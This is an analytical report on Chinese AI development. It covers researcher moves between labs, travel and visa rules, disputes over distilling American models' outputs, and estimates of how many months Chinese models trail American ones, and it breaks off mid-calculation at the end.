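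Zhou Chang's career is the clearest Chinese example. Zhou joined Alibaba in 2017 and became technical lead of its Qwen models, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026). In August or September 2024, Zhou left for ByteDance, citing a lack of computing resources at Alibaba, as Caixin reported. Zhou now leads Seed's work on models that handle text, images and video, and took over its robotics team in June 2026.

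Qwen's staff were still complaining about computing power in March 2026. Cheng reports in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that some asked at an emergency meeting why start-ups could easily buy it from Alibaba Cloud while Alibaba's own model team did not have enough. Zhou Jingren, the cloud business's chief technology officer, blamed "historical factors", though a more obvious reason is that outside customers pay for it.

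For an individual researcher, the number of chips per person matters more than the company's total. Suppose a typical test takes 100 chips for a week. A team of 100 researchers with 1,000 chips could run about 520 tests a year, or roughly five each. A team of 2,000 would need 20,000 chips to run as many tests per researcher. Cheng puts Qwen's core group at about 100 people and Seed at about 2,000, although a later report put Seed at about 1,000 researchers and engineers. ByteDance's advantage per researcher is therefore smaller than its chip purchases suggest.

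The March meeting followed the resignation of Lin Junyang, who had succeeded Zhou Chang as Qwen's technical lead. Lin's departure is harder to attribute to computing power. Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026) describes disagreements over strategy, including over Lin's wish to keep pre-training and post-training together and give Qwen more control of its infrastructure. An insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* blamed Alibaba's practice of setting teams against each other, which had put Lin in competition with another senior scientist, Steven Hoi.

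Several colleagues resigned around the same time as Lin. One investor predicted that Qwen could fall six months to a year behind if the group left. But nine months later, Artificial Analysis ranked Qwen4 Max among the three best Chinese models. Alibaba might have done even better with Lin, but it evidently kept or hired enough capable people to stay competitive.

### Who has moved where

| Researcher | From | To | Date |
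|---|---|---|---|
| Ding Ming | Zhipu | ByteDance | 2024 |
| Zhou Chang | Alibaba | ByteDance | August or September 2024 |
| Wu Yonghui | Google DeepMind | ByteDance | February 2025 |
| Jiang Lu | ByteDance | Apple | 2025 |
| Hui Binyuan | Alibaba | Meta | January 2026 |
| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba | January 2026 |
| Xiao Xuefeng and three colleagues | ByteDance | Tencent | March 2026 |
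| Guo Daya | DeepSeek | ByteDance | April 2026 |

Wu Yonghui was ByteDance's most senior recruit. Wu had spent 17 years at Google and was one of the main researchers behind its Gemini models, according to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*. The appointment came just after DeepSeek's app overtook Doubao in daily users, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*.

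Guo Daya may prove just as important. According to *ByteDance*, an entry in labindex's directory of AI laboratories, Guo was the first author of the paper on R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, and proposed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and training rewards the answers that score above the group's average. Guo joined the Seed team that works on agents, an area where ByteDance was trying to catch up.

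Seed has also lost people it had recruited from abroad. Jiang Lu, who had led Google's VideoPoet project, joined ByteDance in February 2024 to run its video generation research and then left for Apple, according to TMTPost (2025). Qiao Siyuan followed Wu from Google DeepMind to ByteDance in early 2025 but had left by November. DoNews reported that seven core researchers had by then left Seed that year, several for Meta and Apple. Three months later, ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 and took the lead in video despite having lost Jiang.

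About 70 departures in a year isn't many for a unit of Seed's size. That is 7% of staff if Seed has 1,000 people, or 3.5% if it has 2,000. But Tencent was hiring for specific skills. The people it took now work mainly on AI infrastructure and data systems, and Seed had trouble with infrastructure when it tried to train a larger model.

Tencent's hires from Seed in March included Xiao Xuefeng, who had led Seed's visual AI platform and would help run a new infrastructure department at Tencent. GMT8 Press' *Tencent has recruited several key employees from ByteDance Seed* (2026) also lists Huang Qi, who led a training infrastructure team; Yuan Yufeng, who led a reinforcement learning team; and Zhang Chi, an infrastructure engineer. All four report to Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist. Hiring people who have already worked together saves a company some of the time needed to build a team.

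Other former ByteDance employees have started companies. More than 30 of their AI start-ups had raised money by April 2026, according to DoNews, and some compete with ByteDance. The founders gave up access to one of China's largest stocks of chips, so computing power isn't everyone's priority. As founders, they can choose what to build and own a share of the company.

### Pay, virtual shares and non-compete clauses

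In late 2025 ByteDance raised salaries and bonuses for its AI staff and introduced virtual equity, Caixin reported. A virtual share entitles an employee to a payment linked to a value the company calculates, but gives no ownership or vote. A company can link the share to a single unit, such as the one that builds its models. That makes it more like a stake in a start-up, because a successful model would have little effect on the value of a share linked to a whole company with a large advertising business. ByteDance needed such an incentive because Tencent, OpenAI and Meta were all making generous offers to researchers.

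The 5 billion yuan that ByteDance set aside for recruitment and research is a small part of its AI spending. Its original 2026 budget for AI processors was 17 times as large. One ByteDance AI executive called Lin Junyang "at least a USD 100 million talent", Cheng reports. That figure is only an opinion, but it is about a seventh of the 5 billion yuan and would buy 4,000 H100s at $25,000 each. A company paying that much would need to believe that one person could save it a lot of computing power.

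Hiring graduates is cheaper than hiring established researchers. In ByteDance's TopSeed programme, experienced researchers mentor promising recruits. This can work well, as it did at Alibaba, where Lin, the post-training lead Yu Bowen and the coding lead Hui Binyuan all joined straight from university, according to Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three*. All three left in the first months of 2026. Training graduates gives a company good researchers, but it has to pay the market price to keep them once their work is well known.

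Non-compete clauses are meant to slow researchers' moves to rival companies. Chinese law lets an employer bar senior staff and people with access to trade secrets from joining a competitor for up to two years, as long as it compensates them during that time. Alibaba began arbitration against Zhou Chang under such a clause, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba's AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). The clause did not keep Zhou from joining ByteDance, but the threat of a case may still deter people whose new employer wouldn't pay for lawyers.

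### Beijing's travel limits and the Manus case

China's government once advised AI researchers not to visit the United States, and now controls whether some of them can leave China. In early 2025, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned leading researchers and executives against visiting the United States, according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. The officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal how much progress Chinese companies had made, or that the United States might detain them for leverage in negotiations.

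By May 2026, some researchers, founders and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reports that the authorities chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that some had to hand their passports to their employers. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃馨慧, 2026), citing another Bloomberg report, says that in September the authorities told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The government plans to add more people over time, but nobody outside it knows how many are on the list.

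A regulation in force since September 15, 2026 adds a formal penalty. The text published by Xinhua allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. The same article limits the ban to between six months and three years for several other offences but sets no limit for this one. Officials must normally give the reasons in writing but can withhold them if disclosure might affect national security.

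The Cyberspace Administration of China said the regulation targeted people involved in illegal activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But some researchers need approval to travel even though nobody has accused them of anything.

In April 2026, Beijing also blocked Meta's $2 billion deal to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, and demanded that Meta unwind it. While the authorities investigated, they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomberg. Beijing could therefore still act against the company after it moved its headquarters, at least while some of its founders were in China.

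These measures may keep some experts in China, but Bloomberg suggests they could also give younger ones a reason to leave before they become important enough to need approval. The measures could also make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit from Google or Meta. A researcher who returned to China might later be unable to visit relatives or attend a conference abroad, and from September the same could apply to their family.

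### American visas and hiring rules

The United States has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) write in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that actual and proposed limits on student visas since 2018 have left many unsure whether they could finish their degrees. American prosecutors also charged a number of Chinese researchers, but many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

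Two presidential proclamations have added to these obstacles. One, from 2020, keeps out graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military. The other, from September 2025, imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visa applications for people outside the United States.

American law also limits what some Chinese employees can work on. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an American chip company may need a licence before assigning a Chinese engineer to certain projects. The October 2022 chip controls require American citizens and green-card holders to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories. This requirement affects Chinese-born engineers who have settled in the United States, but it doesn't stop a Google researcher from joining ByteDance to build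 language models.

### Where Chinese researchers work

Despite these pressures, most leading Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang, at the Carnegie Endowment, followed 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Those who returned had a large influence for such a small group. They include Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023.

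The bigger change is that fewer seem to leave China to begin with. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of NeurIPS authors who had taken their first degree in China rose from 29% to nearly half, while the share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. If almost everyone at the Chinese institutions had also studied in China, dividing one share by the other shows how many of the Chinese-educated authors worked there:

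- 2019: 11% ÷ 29% ≈ 38%
- 2022: 28% ÷ just under 50% ≈ 60%

The 2019 result is close to the 37% that researchers measured directly, so the method seems reasonable. The method suggests that China went from employing a minority of its best AI graduates to a majority in three years. Pandemic travel restrictions probably account for some of the increase. But Chinese institutions were still doing well in 2025, when Tsinghua University had more authors at NeurIPS than any other institution, with Google second, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

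American laboratories have become more dependent on researchers from China. People with a first degree from China made up 27% of the leading researchers at American institutions in 2019 and 38% in 2022.

DeepSeek has relied heavily on researchers who trained in China. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers credited on its seven main papers. They could trace the careers of 271, and 145 of those (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

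That last figure is consistent with the Carnegie study. Johnston and Zegart started with people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so they were bound to find many who had returned. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who had already built careers in the United States, so their sample favoured those inclined to stay.

Foreign experience appears to be more common among DeepSeek's top researchers. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten are known to have had entirely Chinese careers, although Johnston and Zegart may not have traced all 31. The 80 authors who had spent time at an American institution are also the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China.

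## Training on the outputs of American models

Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips by training their models on answers from stronger American ones. This technique, called distillation, gives them some of the benefit of experiments that an American laboratory has already paid for. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their models around it. ByteDance was not among them, and its managers say they have ruled the technique out, although its language models trail those of several of the accused companies.

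### How one model learns from another

A developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and collects the answers. The developer discards bad answers, such as code that fails when run, and trains a "student" model to reproduce the rest token by token. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to imitate the steps as well as the result.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of several cases it describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive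 query.

Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips, because the student model still needs its own pre-training before it can learn much from such examples. It mostly reduces the number of experiments a developer has to run. Without it, a developer that wants its model to fix software bugs would have to find out by trial and error which problems to set, how to check the attempts and what to reward. The teacher model's answers already reflect what another laboratory worked out. The savings could be large, since Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

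At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 3 trillion tokens of answers would cost a developer $30 million, compared with the earlier estimate of about $1.5 billion for renting the chips to develop a model the size of Qwen3.8-Max. Training that model on the answers would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.5% of the operations needed to pre-train it on 200 trillion tokens.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

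Much distillation is uncontroversial. Large laboratories routinely use their biggest models to train smaller, cheaper ones, and many open-weight models have licences that let other developers train on their outputs. The Chinese government encourages the technique as a way to get cheap AI into factories, though Reuters found no official document telling companies to distil American models.

The dispute is over using another company's model without permission to build a competitor. OpenAI's terms restrict this, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's are similar. Distillation itself isn't illegal, and breaking a provider's terms is normally a matter between the provider and its customer. But at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property.

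In an August 2026 commentary on Huxiu, the writer Hu Zhe points out that American researchers did much the same thing in 2023. Stanford University trained its Alpaca model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, and people celebrated it. The method was the same, but Stanford, unlike a company selling a rival chatbot, released Alpaca for non-commercial research only, partly because of OpenAI's terms.

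### The September 2026 advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies for electronic intelligence, cybersecurity and federal policing, issued a joint advisory on September 8. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in breach of the providers' terms, and say the Chinese government probably knew. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, "not merely a supplement".

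| Company | Period | American models on the agencies' list include |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Grok 4 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Fable 5 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| StepFun, a Shanghai start-up | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 |

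In February, Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. In April, the White House accused China more generally in a memo, which Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes. In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba's Qwen team had made another 28.8 million exchanges in 44 days, Hu writes.

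A provider can count suspicious queries in its own records, so these numbers are reasonably good evidence that someone collected answers on a large scale. They are weaker evidence of how customers used the answers, because the provider can't see whether a customer trained a model on them, tested a model with them, or just needed code written.

Some entries on the agencies' lists are also odd. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of using a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Later updates of V3 and R1 could have been trained on some of them, but two on the list, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to build on.

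The timing also weakens the claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. According to Hu, Fable 5 became publicly available on July 1, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Fifteen days is far too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot might still have added some of Fable 5's answers late in post-training, but they would have had only a minor influence on K3. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI was among the experts who found the accusation technically implausible when the White House first made it in July.

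The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading. They object that it leaves out the cost of distilled data. It also isn't the full cost of developing the model, since DeepSeek's own report presented it as the cost of the official training run, without earlier research and experiments.

### The Chinese replies

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In the full statement, published by Xinhua, the ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. That comparison is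 weak where the Chinese models are open-weight and their licences allow distillation, since OpenAI and Anthropic have given no such permission.

Chinese officials had made the same defence in private in Chengdu. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Alibaba had said in June that it doesn't train its models on the outputs of proprietary ones. But Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba may have stopped since then, or its statement may cover only the models it releases.

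DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned from copied examples of OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data might contain text written by GPT-4. Every developer that trains on recent web pages has this problem. Hu reports that in May 2026, users who asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Chinese which model it was sometimes got the answer "Qwen", probably because of AI-written text on Chinese websites. Such answers are therefore poor evidence of deliberate distillation.

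### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

An Bo, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that public evidence doesn't support the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work, whether or not they used American outputs. An pointed to their progress in training good models with fewer chips and less precise numbers. Some of this work is easy to verify because the companies publish their designs and other developers can run the models. But a model can benefit from both an efficient design and distilled data, so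 evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

The reported quantities seem too small for distillation to have replaced pre-training. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February contained 2,000 tokens, they would add up to 32 billion, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3. That is still a lot for post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. Distillation could therefore have contributed a great deal to coding and agent skills, which the agencies say several of the companies wanted, and much less to general knowledge.

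US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent draws a stronger conclusion: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." This is true of a company that only imitates, but a student model can surpass its teacher through further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The Shanghai researchers raised a more realistic worry, that developers who rely too much on distillation will stop innovating and have to wait for others' breakthroughs.

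Distillation also matters to Washington for military reasons. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes more than 80 papers and patents. In some of them, researchers used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for China's armed forces. Small specialised systems of this kind may need little computing power, so chip restrictions do less to prevent them.

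### ByteDance's reasons for refusing

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, ruled out distillation and told the Seed team to value long-term work over using "other people's outputs" to gain a temporary place in the rankings, according to 罗 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*. 吕 reports that Seed has since tried to enforce the policy by monitoring for unusual use of other companies' models and filtering data from open-source models more strictly, so that researchers can't quietly add such outputs to the training data.

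Zhu Wenjia gave the fullest public explanation in the December 3 speech. Zhu accepted that distillation is the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, but gave two reasons not to use it.

Post-training on data distilled from another laboratory's model brings quick improvement, which makes it hard for a team to tell how good its own pre-training was. A mistake in pre-training may go unnoticed and then reappear in the next, more expensive model. The team also doesn't know how the other laboratory produced the data, so it can't build on the method.

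Zhu also expects the technique to become less useful. Today's models reason largely in words, which another developer can collect. Future models may reason more in "latent space", the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers, which may make the text that outsiders can obtain harder to interpret. Seed has worked on such designs. In October 2025 it released Ouro, a set of small models that run the same layers several times to do more computing before producing each word. 邓 and 张 mention a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a similar design.

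The argument about feedback is sound, but a developer can reduce the problem by post-training one copy of a model with distilled data and another without, then comparing them. This costs more, but the developer has to do the pre-training only once, and that is usually the most expensive part. ByteDance did something similar in 2025 when it released two versions of its Seed-OSS base model, one trained with synthetic instructions and one without, so that researchers could choose. Zhu's point about learning the method still holds, because a comparison wouldn't reveal how the teacher's developer made the data.

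The prediction about latent reasoning is more speculative. Even if models stop reasoning in words, customers will still need readable answers and working code, and a student model can be trained on those. The training data would lack the intermediate steps, which are especially useful for hard problems, so distillation would be less effective but still have some value.

### The cost of refusing, and doubts about the motive

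DoNews, citing The Information, reports that ByteDance employees see the refusal as one reason their language models trail those of other Chinese laboratories. Zhu acknowledged that the company could suffer badly if its technology falls behind. The delay to Doubao 2.2 suggests that improving coding skills without a shortcut is taking time.

The policy seems to predate Zhang's announcement, so it may already have held back Seed 2.0, which was weak at coding in February 2026. Hu describes a report that Seed's staff proposed training on the outputs of American models in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, and again at the end of that year, when they feared falling behind laboratories with Blackwell chips. Senior management backed neither proposal. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some staff suggested distilling only open-weight models, and ByteDance rejected that too. Only one outlet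 reported these three debates.

ByteDance can wait more easily than a start-up because its other businesses pay for its research. Z.AI and Moonshot need customers now to pay for their next models, so the same policy could put them out of business.

ByteDance's past record with the technique is less clean than its current position. In December 2023 The Verge reported that the company had secretly used OpenAI's technology to develop a language model under the name Project Seed. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data to annotate training material early in the project but removed the data around mid-2023. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account and said the company's use had been minimal, but The Verge reported that ByteDance often hit the usage limit. According to Hu, OpenAI never published the results of an investigation.

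Outsiders also dispute the reason for the current policy. *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (Hess, 2026) links it to the risk of American scrutiny, which is greater for ByteDance than for its rivals because of TikTok. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, said that attributing the policy to outside pressure was a guess, and that the company wanted its team to build strong technical foundations.

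Hu finds Liang's account plausible because the ban reportedly covers Chinese open-weight models, which ByteDance could distil without breaking any American company's terms. But using those models still carries some political risk. American officials accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, so if ByteDance trained on K3, they could accuse it of using Claude indirectly. A total ban is also easier to explain to regulators. Both motives would lead to the same policy, and the public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

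The scope of the ban is also uncertain. TechNode noted in August that the original report of Zhang's remarks didn't describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. ByteDance has no obvious reason to stop training small models on the outputs of its own larger ones, and Zhu's plans for more training data could include synthetic text that Seed produces itself.

### Stronger safeguards at American laboratories

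The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The last measure could also give worse answers to honest customers who are mistaken for distillers.

A source quoted in The Business Times partly blamed such safeguards for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which suggests that they were having an effect by late November. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American laboratories clamping down on distillation at the same time as the US government clamped down on rented chips.

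The delay is some evidence that distillation matters, because better safeguards would hardly slow a company that didn't need the outputs. But it doesn't show that distillation is the main source of Z.AI's progress, because a developer that planned its post-training around a supply of data will lose time when that supply shrinks, even if it can eventually produce a substitute. If the safeguards hold, Z.AI will have to learn to make more of that data itself, as ByteDance is already trying to do.

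## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading American models on a general index. In cybersecurity, estimates of the gap from the autumn and winter ranged from four to seven months. Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, but they are still a useful guide to the gap between the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

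### Counting a lag in months

To calculate a lag, take a Chinese model's score on some test, find the first American model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. The lag then depends on which date counts as Kimi's:

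| Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 23 | Moonshot began selling access to the model | 52 days |
| November 4 | Moonshot released the weights | 64 days |
| December 3 | Raschka made the comparison | 93 days |

The October date comes from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). It is the fairest date for judging how quickly Moonshot caught up, because Anthropic never released Fable 5.1's weights. The 93-day figure includes the month after Kimi's weights came out.

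The lag grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, then drops. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which Moonshot had promised for the end of July. If no better Chinese model had appeared in the meantime, the lag would have grown to more than six months by November 4, when K3.1 Pro cut it to two months.

Averages give a steadier measure of the gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of three months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also estimated the gap at four months.

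These comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published data on the company's models, including unreleased ones, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the data cover three internal models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

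If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before it released one, counting from then would lengthen Moonshot's 52-day lag to nearly four months. But Moonshot must also have had K3.1 Pro for some time before selling it, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lag. Neither company has published its delay.

### One model on five tests

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and several groups soon compared it with American models. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The web chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a general measure.

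| Test | American model at the same level | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

CAISI's overall result combines tests of cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics. CAISI calculates it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. Models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they didn't all take the same tests.

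AISI's 70 short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web page, and a model gets five attempts at each. In one of the long attacks, the model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines by completing 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also has fewer of these simulations than short tasks, so it gives the result less weight.

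Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 78.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two were much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs, at 75.3% and 81.0%. All the models scored at least 95% on CAISI's mathematics tests, so those tests couldn't distinguish between them.

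Other benchmarks show a gap similar to PortBench's. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the nine public ones, but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model for a public test, and the answers can end up in the model's training data. The private tests may also cover harder or less familiar work. Under either explanation, the gap on a new task is probably closer to the private figure.

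The choice of test can reverse the trend. On the Intelligence Index, the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, but in the analysis of 17 benchmarks it was narrowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. These results are only a month apart, but R1 could work through problems step by step, which V3 wasn't built to do. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days. Older tests also become too easy to show a difference, so SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for different periods in its history of open models.

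### Cybersecurity in late 2026

Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic at the end of September, notes that the US government's CAISI had called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model that month. It compares GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier.

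The two estimates may refer to the same American model. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's article was between mid-March and mid-April, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But Anthropic gave that model only to trusted defenders, so a method like Raschka's, which counts only publicly available models, would exclude it and could produce a shorter lag.

In the newest government evaluation, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. The result puts Kimi four to five months behind when its weights were released. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July, after narrowing from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

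This is a stronger result for China than it may seem. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April, and in July AISI didn't know whether open models could match them. K3.1 Pro's performance suggests they could, within about the usual time.

As in cybersecurity, the lag in visual reasoning is longer than the general indexes show. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

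### Differences in score, and closed Chinese models

When American models improve suddenly, as they did in April, a model only a few months behind can score less than half as much as they do. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

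Stanford University's AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. This is a gap in scores at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the lag in months has since grown or shrunk. The percentage also depends on the scale. Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 9% (368 points to 337) on the Progress Index in December, and Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi by 5% (58 points to 55) on the Intelligence Index in October.

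Those October scores were unusually good for a Chinese model. Willison reports that Kimi was ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis expected the release of Kimi's weights to reduce the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Only Opus 5.5, released in September, had already reached Kimi's score, so Kimi was between three and eight weeks behind on this index at launch.

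Comparisons of open-weight models leave out closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen4 Max and ByteDance's main Doubao models. Including Qwen4 Max would shorten China's measured lag only if it scored higher than Moonshot's Kimi. Doubao was not in Artificial Analysis's Chinese top three in early December, so ByteDance ranked further behind the American companies than Moonshot did.

### What a compute deficit should cost

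Chinese companies have between a twentieth and a seventh of the world's AI compute. Five American companies own 71%, which is five to fourteen times as much. A simple calculation suggests that this gap should put Chinese models about a year or more behind.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the efficiency of AI training improves about sixfold a year. A developer could then reach this year's level of capability next year with a sixth of the computing power. Suppose that Chinese developers have the same methods as American ones but an eighth of the computing power. They will reach a given level once the computing power it requires has fallen eightfold:

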